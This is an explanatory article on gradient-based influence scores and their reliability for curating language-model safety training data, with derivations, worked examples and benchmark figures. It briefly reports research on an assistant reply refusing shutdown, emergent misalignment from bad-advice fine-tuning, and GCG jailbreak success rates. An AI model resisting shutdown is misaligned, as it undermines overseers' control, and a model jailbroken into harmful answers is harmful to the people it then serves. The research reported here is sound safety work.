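# Can gradient-based data attribution be trusted to choose safety training data?

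## What attribution scores claim, and how they are used to choose safety data

Data attribution estimates how much each training example contributed to a given output or behaviour of a trained model. Gradient-based methods compare the direction in which an example pushes the model's parameters during training with the direction that would strengthen the behaviour. This comparison gives each example a number called an influence score. Researchers have used these scores to explain single predictions and to look for wrong labels. Some now use them to choose training examples intended to make a language model safe.

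### How training produces refusals

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a text. Its behaviour depends on its weights, which are the strengths of the connections between its nodes. A large model has billions of weights. The loss measures how badly the model predicted. For one token, it is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.30. The gradient of the loss is a list with one entry per weight, and each entry is the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight increased. Training computes the gradient on one batch of examples at a time and moves the weights a small step in the opposite direction. Each training example also has its own gradient, and attribution methods use these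 individual gradients.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how developers train models in stages. Pretraining trains the model on billions or trillions of pieces of text and other content, which produces a base model with broad knowledge but no consistent way of answering. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then continues training on example prompts paired with the responses the model should give. Preference training uses preference pairs, each made up of a prompt and two responses, one of which a person or another model has marked as better. One common method, direct preference optimization (DPO), raises the probability of the better response relative to the worse one.

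A safety refusal is a reply in which the model declines a harmful request. Developers teach refusals in both later stages, using harmful prompts followed by a refusal in fine-tuning and pairs in which the refusal is the better response in preference tuning. The open post-training recipe *Tulu 3* (2024) uses 939,344 fine-tuning prompts, about 111,000 of them meant to teach safety and the refusal of unsuitable requests. Retraining an 8-billion-parameter model without the safety datasets lowered its average on six safety tests from 93.1 to 74.7 and hardly changed most other scores. Preference tuning also lowered the safety average of the model trained on the full data, to 87.2, even though the pool of preference prompts included safety prompts.

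Training examples that affect a model's safety may not be labelled as such. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) starts from earlier findings that fine-tuning on ordinary instruction data can make a model easier to jailbreak, that is, to trick into answering requests it should refuse. If a small share of harmless-looking examples causes most of that damage, a developer would like to know which ones.

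### The leave-one-out question

Researchers can feasibly measure a whole dataset's effect on a model by retraining without it. Data attribution is meant to determine the same thing for a single example, which is how the model would behave if that example had been absent. The direct method is leave-one-out retraining, which means training again without the example and measuring the difference.

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, called retraining for each example prohibitively slow, and it still is for a current dataset. The 8-billion-parameter model in *Tulu 3* took 32 GPUs six hours to fine-tune, or 192 GPU-hours. Repeating that run for each of the 939,344 prompts would take about 180 million GPU-hours, or some 640 years on the same 32 GPUs. A single run per example would probably not be enough, either. Five runs of that recipe on identical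 data with different random seeds gave average benchmark scores between 59.8 and 60.1, and one example in nearly a million almost certainly has a smaller effect than that 0.3-point spread.

### The influence formula

Influence functions, which Koh and Liang brought into deep learning from robust statistics, predict the effect of deleting a training example without retraining the model. The prediction is based on how the model would change if the example counted very slightly more in training.

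Write L(z, θ) for the loss on example z when the weights are θ, and J(θ) for the average loss over all n training examples. Suppose training has found the weights θ̂ that make J as small as possible. Now give one example z a little extra weight ε, so that training minimises

J(θ) + ε L(z, θ).

The best weights shift from θ̂ to θ̂ + Δ. At any minimum the gradient is zero, hence

∇J(θ̂ + Δ) + ε ∇L(z, θ̂ + Δ) = 0.

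Expand this to first order, keeping only terms proportional to ε or Δ. The gradient ∇J(θ̂) is already zero, because θ̂ was the old minimum. Moving away from it by Δ changes the gradient by HΔ, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, which describes its curvature. What remains is HΔ + ε ∇L(z, θ̂) = 0, and so

Δ = −ε H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂).

That is the predicted movement of the weights. To get from weights to behaviour, choose a number f that measures the behaviour, for instance the log-probability that the model gives to a set of unsafe responses. A small movement Δ changes f by ∇f(θ̂)ᵀΔ. Dividing by ε gives the influence score:

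score(z) = −∇f(θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂).

In words, the score is minus the target gradient times the inverse Hessian times the example's gradient. Removing z amounts to setting ε = −1/n, so the predicted change in f is −score(z)/n. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae et al., 2023) starts from the same derivation for language models of up to 52 billion parameters.

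Koh and Liang describe the inverse Hessian as the resistance of the other training points. One more example hardly shifts the weights where the loss curves steeply, because the rest of the data holds them in place, but the same push moves them a long way where the loss is nearly flat. In a simple classifier that tells handwritten 1s from 7s, they found that every training image of a 7 appeared to help the classifier recognise a given test 7 when the Hessian was left out. Many of those images turned out to hurt once it was included.

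The formula is cheap for a reason of ordering. One can compute ∇f(θ̂)ᵀH⁻¹ once for the target behaviour, then multiply it by the gradient of each training example in turn, with no retraining at all. (For a large model even H is too big to write down, and practical methods approximate it or leave it out.)

Papers use different sign conventions for attribution scores, so it is easy to read a ranking backwards. Koh and Liang define f as the loss on a test example, so a positive score marks a training example that makes the prediction worse. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) puts a minus sign in front of the same quantity, so a positive score means that removing the example should lower the model's confidence. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Data Attribution*, derive the score as the effect of removing an example,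 which also flips the sign. From here on, f rises with the behaviour under study, and a positive score marks an example that is estimated to push the model towards that behaviour. The highest-scoring examples are therefore candidates for removal if the behaviour is unsafe, and the ones to keep if it is a good refusal.

When f is the log-probability of the target responses, ∇f is the negative of their loss gradient, so the two minus signs in the score cancel. A training example therefore scores high when its gradient, after correction for curvature, points in the same direction as the target's. Methods that drop the Hessian compare the directions without this correction, a measure known as gradient similarity.

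### Three assumptions and three numbers

The derivation assumes that the loss is strictly convex, meaning it is shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point. It also assumes that training has converged to that point, so that ∇J(θ̂) is zero, and that the change in the data is small enough for a straight line to approximate the curve. Language models violate the convexity and convergence assumptions. Many different settings of the weights can fit the training data equally well, as Grosse and colleagues point out, and developers usually stop before convergence to save money and avoid overfitting, which affects the stability of the scores.

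The small-change assumption can make the prediction wrong even when the other two assumptions hold exactly. For example, suppose the training data are 1, 2 and 9, and the model is a single weight θ that estimates their mean. If the loss for each number x is ½(θ − x)², the average loss is a convex quadratic with its minimum at θ = 4 and a Hessian of 1. The gradient for the number 9 is 4 − 9 = −5, so its score for the behaviour "a high estimate" is +5, and the formula predicts that removing it will change the estimate by −5/3, or about −1.67. Removing it actually changes the estimate by −2.5, from 4 to 1.5, the mean of 1 and 2.

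| Number removed | Score | Predicted change | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3 | +1.00 | +1.50 |
| 2 | −2 | +0.67 | +1.00 |
| 9 | +5 | −1.67 | −2.50 |

The formula underestimates the change because it uses the curvature of the full dataset, but removing a number also removes its share of the curvature. The exact change for the number 9 is 5ε/(1 + ε), and the formula keeps only the 5ε. With ε = −1/3, the exact change is 1.5 times the formula's estimate. With a million numbers and one removed, it would be 1.000001 times the estimate, a negligible difference.

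All three predictions are wrong by the same factor, so the ranking is exactly right, and the ranking is mostly what a curator needs. But the factor is the same only because the three numbers contribute equal curvature. In a regression with several inputs, removing an unusual example reduces the curvature more than removing a typical one. The formula then understates the unusual example's effect by more, and can rank two examples in the wrong order.

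### From scores to a training set

To curate data with influence scores, a curator first chooses a target set of prompts and responses that represent the behaviour. The curator scores all the training data against this set, then removes the examples at one end of the ranking, keeps only a selected part of the data, or gives some examples more weight than others. The curator then retrains the model from the same starting point and tests the behaviour. Having less data can change behaviour by itself, so a fair test also needs a random-removal baseline, which is a model retrained after removing the same number of examples at random. In *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee trained a model on an equal mixture of risky financial advice and harmless chat. Deleting a random half of the mixture lowered the rate of misaligned answers from 18.7% to 13.9%.

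Reddy and colleagues applied the procedure to the whole Tulu 3 fine-tuning set. Their target set was 43,469 unsafe responses from SafeRLHF, a public collection of prompts with safe and unsafe answers. They scored each training example by gradient similarity, without the Hessian, removed the top 20%, and named the remainder SafeTulu. Scoring took about an hour on eight GPUs. They then fine-tuned small models from three families on SafeTulu and attacked them with GCG, which searches for a string of characters that gets a model to comply when added to a harmful request. The attack succeeded 37% of the time on the Qwen model, compared with 47.7% after training on the full set and 47.3% when a language model chose the 20% to remove. They also propose using the method to give more weight to data that favours a safe behaviour, such as well-calibrated abstention, but they did not test this.

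In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B, an open model, on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, all of them harmful. This induced emergent misalignment, which is broadly harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad data. To build the attribution target, they sampled ten answers from the fine-tuned model to each of 44 questions, had another model grade them, and weighted the gradients so that misaligned and aligned answers counted in opposite directions. Removing a random 20% of the training data barely changed the misalignment rate of about 45%. Removing the 20% with the highest scores lowered it to about 40%, and removing the 20% with the lowest scores raised it to almost 55%. Each figure comes from twelve retrainings. The scores were plainly informative, but removing the highest-scoring examples left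 most of the misalignment in place.

In both cases the curators used the scores for more than their derivation supports. The formula estimates how one model, near its finished weights, would change if one example counted slightly more or less. SafeTulu's curators deleted about 188,000 examples at once and fine-tuned afresh. The gradients also came from a Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters, while the models trained on the result were larger and mostly from other families. Reddy and colleagues reply that they use the scores only to rank examples, so the scores' magnitudes need not be right, and their retraining results partly support this. However, Paulo and colleagues found that filtering with the scores works best for the model that produced them and carries over only partly to others.

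### Other ways to choose

Gradients are not the only way to rank training data, and any claim for them has to hold up against simpler selectors.

A safety classifier is a model trained on labelled text to output the probability that a prompt or response is harmful. Paulo and colleagues used one called WildGuard as their main comparison. It classified all the bad advice as unsafe, so they ranked the examples by its probabilities instead.

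An LLM judge is a general language model that reads each training example and scores it against a written description of the behaviour. The judge in the SafeTulu comparison scored every example from 0 to 5 for safety. Rosser and Lee's judge used a scale from −5 to 5, with a separate description for each behaviour they wanted to remove.

An activation probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations, the internal values it computes as it processes a text. Rosser and Lee generated some responses that strongly showed a behaviour and others that showed its opposite. They fitted a logistic regression to distinguish the activations of the two groups, then applied it to the training set.

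Representation similarity scores an example by how close its activations are to those of the target behaviour, without training a classifier. *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, does this for preference pairs. It subtracts the activations of the rejected response from those of the accepted one and compares the difference with a vector for the unwanted behaviour. Goodfire calls this vector a probe, but it is an average of activation differences. *Concept Influence* (2026), which filtered harmful data out of the Open Assistant chat dataset, reports that filters using such vectors did about as well as influence-based ones with roughly a tenth of the compute.

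Reddy and colleagues argue that gradients are useful because a classifier or a judge looks at what an example contains, while a gradient describes how the example would change the model. This argument is strongest when the damaging data looks innocent. When the harm is visible in the text, a judge that reads the text may be enough. Activations also give a view of the model's internals, without requiring a backward pass. To rank 378,000 preference pairs, Goodfire spent about $30 on GPU time for activations once it had built the vector, $320 on a gradient-based method, and $500 on fees for an LLM judge.

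## How gradient-based scores are computed for large models

The influence formula multiplies the target gradient by the inverse of the Hessian, a matrix with one row and one column for every weight. For a model with 8 billion weights, the Hessian has 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries, which would fill about 256 million terabytes at four bytes each. Inverting it by the usual methods would take some 5 × 10²⁹ arithmetic operations. Treating each layer separately still leaves matrices that are too large. The largest weight matrix in OLMo 3 7B is 4,096 by 11,008, according to *LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026), and its block of the Hessian alone would fill about 8,000 terabytes.

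Some notation will keep the formulas short. Let g(z) be the loss gradient of training example z, and let q be −∇f(θ̂). With a log-probability as f, q is the target's loss gradient, and the influence score becomes

score(z) = qᵀ H⁻¹ g(z),

and practical methods differ mainly in what they put in place of H⁻¹.

### Iterative solvers

Computing the score requires only the product H⁻¹q, a list with one number per weight, rather than H⁻¹ itself. An iterative solver starts with a guess x and corrects it until Hx is close to q. Each correction uses the product of H with a list of numbers, which a computer can calculate without constructing H, using about as much computation as a gradient.

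Conjugate gradient is the standard solver for large systems of this kind, but each of its steps runs over the whole training set. Koh and Liang preferred LiSSA, as Grosse and colleagues recount, because it can work from small random batches. LiSSA starts from r₀ = q and repeats

rⱼ = q + (I − α(H + λI)) rⱼ₋₁,

where I is the identity matrix, λ is the damping constant and α is a scaling factor. After enough steps, αrⱼ approaches (H + λI)⁻¹q.

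In a model with one weight, if q = 1, α = 1 and the damped curvature is 0.5, the sequence runs 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and approaches the correct answer, 1/0.5 = 2. If the damped curvature is 3, the sequence runs 1, −1, 3, −5 and diverges. So in a larger model, α has to be small enough for the direction with the highest curvature, which makes directions with low curvature converge very slowly. Where α times the curvature is 0.001, the answer is still 37% too small after 1,000 steps.

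In principle, LiSSA uses the full curvature, changed only by damping. Its error comes from stopping early and from batch noise. Accurate results often take thousands of steps, and the solver must restart for every new target.

When LiSSA runs for too few steps, its scores can be less accurate than scores that ignore curvature. *DataInf* (Kwon, Wu and colleagues, 2023) ran it for ten steps on a language model fine-tuned with low-rank adapters (LoRA), which are small trainable matrices added to a frozen model. On one dataset, LiSSA's scores had a correlation of 0.45 with exactly computed scores, compared with 0.50 when curvature was left out. Ten steps is very few, so this is evidence against short runs of LiSSA but only weak evidence about how it performs over a long run.

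### The Gauss-Newton and Fisher matrices

Because training usually stops short of a minimum, the Hessian can have negative eigenvalues, meaning that the loss curves downwards in some directions, and LiSSA diverges along any of these that damping does not correct. Grosse and colleagues therefore replace H with the Gauss-Newton Hessian

G = E[Jᵀ H_out J].

Here J contains the rate at which each output of the network changes with each weight, H_out is the curvature of the loss with respect to those outputs, and E is an average over the data. The replacement drops the curvature of the network itself, treating the outputs as if they changed linearly with the weights. G has no negative eigenvalues, so G + λI is invertible for any positive λ.

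For a language model, G is equal to the Fisher information matrix. To estimate it, one samples tokens from the model's own predictions, computes the gradient g for each sample, and averages the products ggᵀ. Many cheaper methods skip the sampling and use the gradients of the real training data, which gives the empirical Fisher

F = (1/n) Σᵢ gᵢgᵢᵀ.

F is convenient because attribution needs those gradients anyway, but Grosse and colleagues warn that it has less favourable properties than the true Fisher. One reason is that F measures how badly the model fits its data as well as how sharply the loss curves. In the earlier example with the numbers 1, 2 and 9, the gradients at the mean are 3, 2 and −5, so F is 12.7, while the Hessian is 1. This discrepancy rescales every score equally when there is a single weight, but it can change the ranking when there are many.

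### EK-FAC

G is as large as H, so it still needs compressing. EK-FAC, the method Grosse and colleagues used, compresses it by using the structure of each layer.

It first treats the layers as independent, which leaves one block of G per layer and sets all the curvature between layers to zero.

It then splits each block into two small matrices. Take a layer with M inputs and P outputs. For a single token, the gradient of its weights is the product of two lists, the inputs a and the gradient s at the outputs. If a and s are statistically independent, the layer's block is

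G_layer ≈ A ⊗ S, with A = E[aaᵀ] and S = E[ssᵀ].

The symbol ⊗ is the Kronecker product, which multiplies each entry of one matrix by the whole of the other. A is M × M and S is P × P, so A ⊗ S is MP × MP. Its inverse is A⁻¹ ⊗ S⁻¹, so we can invert the two smaller matrices instead of the large one. The method described so far is an older one called K-FAC.

The "E" in EK-FAC stands for "eigenvalue-corrected". The eigenvectors of A and S together define a set of directions in the layer's weight space. K-FAC sets the curvature along each direction to the product of an eigenvalue of A and an eigenvalue of S. EK-FAC keeps the directions but measures the curvature along each one directly, as the average squared gradient in that direction. The correction matters in a language model because a text's gradient is a sum over its tokens, which are not independent. Grosse and colleagues fit A and S as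 though the tokens were independent, then compute the eigenvalues from whole-text gradients.

The score is now easy to compute. Write q̃ᵢ and g̃ᵢ for the coordinates of the two gradients along direction i, and Λᵢ for the measured curvature. Then

score(z) = Σᵢ q̃ᵢ g̃ᵢ(z) / (Λᵢ + λ),

summed over all directions in all layers. As in the original formula, a match counts for less where the curvature is high.

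For the 4,096 by 11,008 matrix, the eigenvectors and eigenvalues take up about four times as much memory as the weights themselves, which is substantial but far less than 8,000 terabytes. Grosse and colleagues fitted only the multilayer perceptron layers, which hold most of a transformer's weights, and ignored influence that passes through the attention weights. They checked the scores against a modified form of retraining that holds the model close to its finished weights. EK-FAC scores agreed with the retraining results about as well as LiSSA scores did, on small networks and on a language model with 810 million parameters. Both methods did better than the plain product of the gradients.

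Calculating the gradient of every training example still takes a lot of compute, and these gradients are too large to save at full size. To avoid a separate pass over the data for each target, Grosse and colleagues compress the curvature-corrected target gradients so that hundreds fit in memory, then compare each training gradient with all of them at once.

### DataInf for low-rank adapters

EK-FAC depends on the architecture of the network, and Kwon and colleagues argue that applying it to LoRA-tuned models is not straightforward. DataInf starts from the empirical Fisher, one layer at a time, and swaps two operations. The correct procedure averages the matrices gᵢgᵢᵀ + λI and then inverts the average. DataInf inverts each matrix and then averages the inverses. Each inverse has a simple closed form, and the score for a layer becomes

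score(z) = (1/λ) [ q·g(z) − (1/n) Σᵢ (q·gᵢ)(gᵢ·g(z)) / (λ + |gᵢ|²) ].

The first term is the dot product of the two gradients. The second subtracts the part of that product that comes from directions the training data already covers. The calculation only requires storing vectors with one entry per trainable weight in the layer, rather than a full matrix.

Averaging the separate inverses only approximates the inverse of the average. For example, with one weight, λ = 1, and two examples whose gradients are 0 and 2, the average squared gradient is 2, so the correct inverse is 1/(2 + 1) = 1/3. The separate inverses are 1/(0 + 1) = 1 and 1/(4 + 1) = 1/5, which average 0.6, nearly twice the correct value. With one weight, the two procedures agree only when all the gradients have the same size. Kwon and colleagues prove an upper bound on the error that grows with the square of the number of weights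 in a layer, so they recommend the method for small adapters.

The DataInf paper tests its method on RoBERTa-large, which is small enough for the exact layer-by-layer calculation. In one comparison, DataInf's scores had a correlation of 0.64 with the exact scores, compared with 0.45 for LiSSA. DataInf's correlation generally fell as the adapters grew. Computing 4,500 scores on another dataset took 13 seconds with DataInf and more than three hours with the exact calculation. But the exact calculation uses a formula that is itself approximate, so even its scores may differ from the results of retraining.

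### Random projection: TRAK, LoGra and LoRIF

Another approach first shrinks the gradients with a random projection, which multiplies each gradient by the same random matrix to produce a much shorter vector of k numbers. Dot products between the short vectors are close to those between the original gradients, with a typical error of about 1/√k times the product of the two gradients' norms. For k = 4,096, that is 1.6% of the product. This error is small compared with the dot product of two gradients that point the same way, but it can exceed the dot product of two that are only weakly aligned.

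*TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) combines projection with an approximation that treats the network, near its final weights, as a linear model whose input features are the network's gradients. A classifier then becomes a logistic regression, for which statisticians have long had a good leave-one-out estimate. That estimate divides an example's influence by 1 − h, where h is the example's share of the curvature. In the example with 1, 2 and 9, each number has a share of 1/3, so dividing by 2/3 supplies the factor of 1.5 that the influence formula missed.

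Wang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution*, give a common form that TRAK and LoGra both resemble:

score(z) = qᵀP (PᵀFP + λI)⁻¹ Pᵀg(z).

Projecting the gradients down to k dimensions leaves only a k × k matrix to invert, but it permanently discards some directions, and the best damping depends on k. Like the original formula, the projected score doesn't divide by 1 − h, where h is the training example's leverage, so it understates the effect of unusual examples.

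Park and colleagues compared TRAK with datamodels, which fit scores to the results of thousands of retrained models. On an image classifier and a BERT language model, TRAK predicted the outputs of retrained models about as well as datamodels did and ran 100 to 1,000 times faster. The largest text model they studied had 300 million parameters. For larger models, the size of the projection matrix P becomes a problem. Projecting the gradient of the 4,096 by 11,008 matrix to 4,096 numbers would require a P with 185 billion entries.

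LoGra replaces P with two small matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for its outputs, and projects the lists a and s separately before multiplying them together. With 64 dimensions on each side, the result still has 4,096 numbers, but the two matrices have fewer than a million entries in total. A user saves the projected gradient of every training example once and can then score new targets against the saved file.

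That file can be very large. Li and colleagues needed 575 GiB for LoGra's most accurate setting on GPT-2 small, which has only 124 million parameters, with 232,585 training texts. They measured accuracy with the linear datamodeling score (LDS), the rank correlation between a method's predictions and the outputs of models retrained on random subsets of the data. LoGra scored 0.31 with that file but only 0.14 with a 36 GiB file. EK-FAC scored 0.39 and stored 2.1 GiB, but it recomputed the training gradients and took 20 hours to score 487 targets. LoGra took three and a half minutes once it had built the file.

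LoRIF compresses LoGra's file in two ways. It stores each projected gradient, which is a small matrix, as the product of two thin ones. It also keeps only the r strongest directions of the projected curvature, which gives

score(z) = (1/λ) [ q·g(z) − Σᵢ σᵢ²/(σᵢ² + λ) q′ᵢ g′ᵢ(z) ],

where q and g(z) are now the projected gradients, q′ᵢ and g′ᵢ are their coordinates along direction i, and σᵢ² is the total squared length of the training gradients along it. As in DataInf, the score is a dot product minus a correction for directions that the training data shares. If r is zero, only the dot product remains.

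The most compressed version of LoRIF keeps only about 30% to 39% of each gradient's squared length in GPT-2 small and OLMo 3 7B. At one setting on GPT-2 small, it shrank the file from 2,298 GiB to 17 GiB, but the LDS fell from 0.35 to 0.21. Li and colleagues use the saved space for larger projections. With a 511 GiB file, LoRIF reached an LDS of 0.34, slightly better than LoGra.

### Scores without curvature: TracIn and LESS

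TracIn starts from the steps of training. If the model takes one step of size η on example z, the weights move by −ηg(z), and to first order the target's loss falls by η q·g(z). TracIn adds up these reductions over saved copies of the model, known as checkpoints:

score(z) = Σₜ ηₜ qₜ·gₜ(z).

The subscript t means that the gradients and the step size come from checkpoint t. A user stores the checkpoints and computes every gradient once at each checkpoint. With a single checkpoint, the method reduces to a plain dot product of gradients.

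TracIn leaves out the curvature, so it doesn't account for what the rest of training does after a step. Suppose a model has two weights, with curvature 100 along the first and 1 along the second, and the target gradient is (1, 1). Example A has gradient (2, 0) and example B has gradient (0, 1). The dot product gives A a score of 2 and B a score of 1. The influence formula reverses the order, giving A 0.02 and B 1, because training on the other data would undo almost all of A's change to the first weight.

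Such reversals seem to be common in practice. On GPT-2 small, Li and colleagues computed dot products from projected gradients of the same size as LoGra's. Without the curvature correction, the LDS dropped from 0.31 to 0.06. The difference was smaller on OLMo 3 7B, where they took one extra training step on the top-ranked examples and measured how much more probable the target became. The gain was 0.41% for dot products and 0.55% for LoGra. This test measures the immediate effect of a step, which is what a dot product estimates, so it probably overstates how well methods without curvature perform.

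LESS, a method for selecting instruction-tuning data, changes TracIn in two respects. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *dattri-LLM*, describe it as TracIn over optimizer-adjusted gradients with a cosine as the measure of similarity. The optimizer is Adam, which keeps a running average m of each weight's gradient and another, v, of its square. In place of g(z), LESS uses the step that Adam would take on the example:

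Γ(z) = m̂ / (√v̂ + ε), with m and v updated by g(z).

The hats mark a standard correction for the early steps of training, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. LESS then projects the gradients and sums the cosines over checkpoints:

score(z) = Σₜ ηₜ cos(Pᵀqₜ, PᵀΓₜ(z)).

Adam's update rule has to be applied before the projection, because it treats each weight separately and the projection mixes the weights together. The user then stores one short list of numbers for each example at each checkpoint, along with Adam's running averages from training.

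Dividing by √v̂ reproduces the size of Adam's steps. It is not a curvature correction, because it does not estimate how far training on the other data would move the weights back. In the example with two weights, A and B have the same plain cosine with the target, 0.71, although the influence formula gives B fifty times A's score. The cosine also discards gradient length, so doubling the length of an example's gradient would leave its plain cosine unchanged but double its predicted effect in the influence formula.

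LESS-type scores therefore measure gradient similarity, which indicates whether a training step on an example would move the model in a useful direction at that point in training. They do not strictly estimate the effect of leave-one-out retraining, because they do not account for how removing an example would change what the model learns from the remaining data, and they have no scale for predicting the size of a change. For example, a cosine of 0.2 does not correspond to any particular rise in refusals. The scores may still rank examples usefully, but only retraining can show whether they do.

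Safety work uses both kinds of score. SafeTulu's ranking came from gradient similarity, so the limits just described apply to it. Grosse and colleagues used EK-FAC to look for pretraining texts that influenced a reply in which an AI assistant refuses to be shut down. They did not filter any data.

The table compares the methods. Its LDS figures come from Li and colleagues' tests on GPT-2 small. For the methods that store gradients, the figures are from the tests with the largest files.

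| Method | Curvature kept | What a user stores | What it drops | LDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conjugate gradient, LiSSA | Whole damped matrix, through products | One solution per target | Whatever is unsolved when the solver stops | – |
| EK-FAC | One factored block per layer | Eigenvectors and eigenvalues | Curvature between layers | 0.39 |
| DataInf | Average of separate inverses, per layer | Lists the size of the adapter | Exact order of averaging and inverting | – |
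| TRAK, LoGra | Empirical Fisher after projection | Projected gradient of every example | Directions lost in projection | 0.31 (LoGra) |
| LoRIF | Strongest directions after projection | Two thin matrices per example and layer | Weak directions, detail in each gradient | 0.34 |
| TracIn | None | Checkpoints | All curvature, later training | 0.06 (one checkpoint) |
| LESS | None | Projected gradients, Adam's averages | All curvature, later training, gradient length | – |

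### What a run costs now

Attribution can now be run on large fine-tuning sets. Li and colleagues indexed all 3.8 million fine-tuning examples of Apertus, an open model with 70 billion parameters, on two H200 GPUs, cutting each example to 512 tokens. With LoRIF, the run took 186 to 200 hours and produced 334 GiB to 1.3 TiB of saved files. Scoring a batch of 1,000 targets then took 4 to 14 minutes. With LoGra, the file was 1.8 TiB, each batch took 18 minutes, and the top-ranked examples raised the target's probability less. Nobody has computed an LDS at this size, because it would mean retraining the 70-billion-parameter model many times.

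The dattri-LLM library covers several of these methods, including TracIn, LESS and EK-FAC. It can save a gradient either as the full matrix or as the two lists a and s for each token, and uses whichever form makes the next calculation need less compute. Liu and colleagues tested a 110-billion-parameter model on four H200s. They processed 6.9 training texts per second with plain dot products and 5.6 with a projected form of EK-FAC, so keeping some curvature added about a quarter to the running time.

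For a 7-billion-parameter model, the projected EK-FAC handled 84 texts per second. At that rate, processing the whole Tulu 3 fine-tuning set would take about three hours if no example were longer than 512 tokens. With a 110-billion-parameter model, it would take about two days.

Projection still reduces accuracy. Liu and colleagues removed 50 training texts one at a time from a short training run of OLMo 3 7B and compared the measured changes with the scores. Full EK-FAC reached a rank correlation of 0.40 in 57 minutes, while the projected form reached 0.30 in two minutes. On GPT-2, methods that follow the training run itself, such as SOURCE and MAGIC, matched the results of retraining more closely, but they exceeded the memory or disk limits on the 7-billion-parameter model.

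## Why influence estimates become unstable in non-convex networks

EK-FAC, LoGra and similar methods all approximate the same formula, which assumes a strictly convex loss and converged weights. Deep networks violate both assumptions, so even an exact calculation could be wrong.

### How each assumption fails

A flat direction is a combination of weight changes that leaves the training loss the same. Suppose a model outputs a + b, the sum of its two weights, and the training data are again 1, 2 and 9. Every pair of weights that adds up to 4 fits equally well. The loss has a curvature of 2 in the direction where both weights rise together, and zero where one rises as the other falls. A Hessian with zero curvature in some direction is singular, which means it has no inverse, because inverting it would require dividing by zero. Damping replaces the zero with λ. If λ is 0.001, the product of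 the target's and a training example's gradient components along that direction is multiplied by 1,000. The training gradients in this small model have no component along that direction, but a large network has many nearly flat directions with small gradient components along them, so the scores can depend heavily on λ.

Flat directions also allow retraining to end at different weights depending on where it starts. Suppose one training example requires a = 1 and another requires a + b = 3. Training from a = b = 0 reaches a = 1, b = 2, which fits both examples exactly. Both gradients are then zero, so the influence formula predicts that removing the second example will change nothing. Continuing to train from these weights without the second example also changes nothing, because they still fit the first. But training from zero without it gives a = 1, b = 0, and the model's output for the removed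 example is 1 instead of 3.

Where the loss curves downwards in some direction, the curvature is negative, and dividing by it reverses the sign of that direction's contribution to the influence score. With a curvature of −0.1, a gradient match of 1 contributes −100 if the damping is 0.09 and +100 if it is 0.11. The Gauss-Newton matrix prevents these reversals. However, a non-convex loss can also have several minima, and removing an example may lead a new training run to a different one. A calculation based on the curvature around the original minimum cannot predict this.

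The derivation assumes that the gradient of the average loss is zero, which isn't true when training stops early. Suppose training on 1, 2 and 9 stops at an estimate of 3.5, short of the minimum at 4. Further training without the 9 takes the estimate to 1.5, a change of −2. Further training on all three numbers would have raised it to 4, so removing the 9 accounts for −2.5 and the extra training for +0.5. In a large dataset, removing one example has so little effect that the extra training can easily outweigh it.

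The influence function formula is a first-order expansion, so its error becomes large when the curvature of the loss changes quickly near the trained weights. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2020) suggested that very high curvature in deep networks makes the expansion inaccurate. But high curvature alone does not cause this error, because if the loss is exactly quadratic, the formula is accurate for small changes in the data however high the curvature is.

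### The 2020 tests on image classifiers

Basu and colleagues began with Iris, a set of 150 flowers with four measurements each, because networks for it are small enough to compute the Hessian exactly. They used Spearman correlation to compare the influence scores with the results of retraining. This correlation is 1 when two rankings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated. For a network with one hidden layer of five units, the correlation was 0.97 when they trained it with weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Without weight decay the Hessian was singular, so they added damping of 0.001, and the correlation was 0.508.

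Influence estimates were less accurate for larger networks. Widening the hidden layer from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56. Adding layers also lowered it, while the highest curvature of the loss rose. For one of the deeper networks, increasing the weight decay from 0.03 to 0.075 reduced the curvature and raised the correlation from 0.47 to 0.72. An approximate solver did only slightly worse than the exact Hessian, so most of the inaccuracy on Iris came from the influence formula, not from the difficulty of computing it.

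They then tested larger networks on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes). For each network, they chose a test image, took the 40 training images with the highest scores for it, and measured the effect of removing each one. The table gives the Spearman correlations, with weight decay unless otherwise noted in the heading.

| Network | MNIST, highest-loss image | MNIST, median-loss image | CIFAR-10, highest-loss image | CIFAR-10, highest-loss image, no weight decay |
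|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small CNN | 0.87 | 0.82 | – | – |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.69 | 0.09 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| VGG14 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.14 |

Two unrelated rankings of 40 images typically have a correlation within about 0.16 of zero, so small differences in the table mean little. The drop on MNIST from 0.87 to 0.22 is much too large to be due to chance. The results on CIFAR-10 were better, and for three of the networks they were better still without weight decay, the opposite of the result on Iris. Basu and colleagues could not establish the cause, but they suggest that these networks had less spare capacity on CIFAR-10, which is a harder task than MNIST.

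The correlation also depended on the test image and on how highly the training images scored. For the small CNN, which has 2,600 weights, it ranged from 0.38 to 0.92 across test images when measured on the 100 highest-scoring training images. It was much lower for training images around the 30th percentile of the scores. This matters for data selection because those 100 images were less than 2% of the training set, while a curator who removes the top 20% relies on the ranking much further down.

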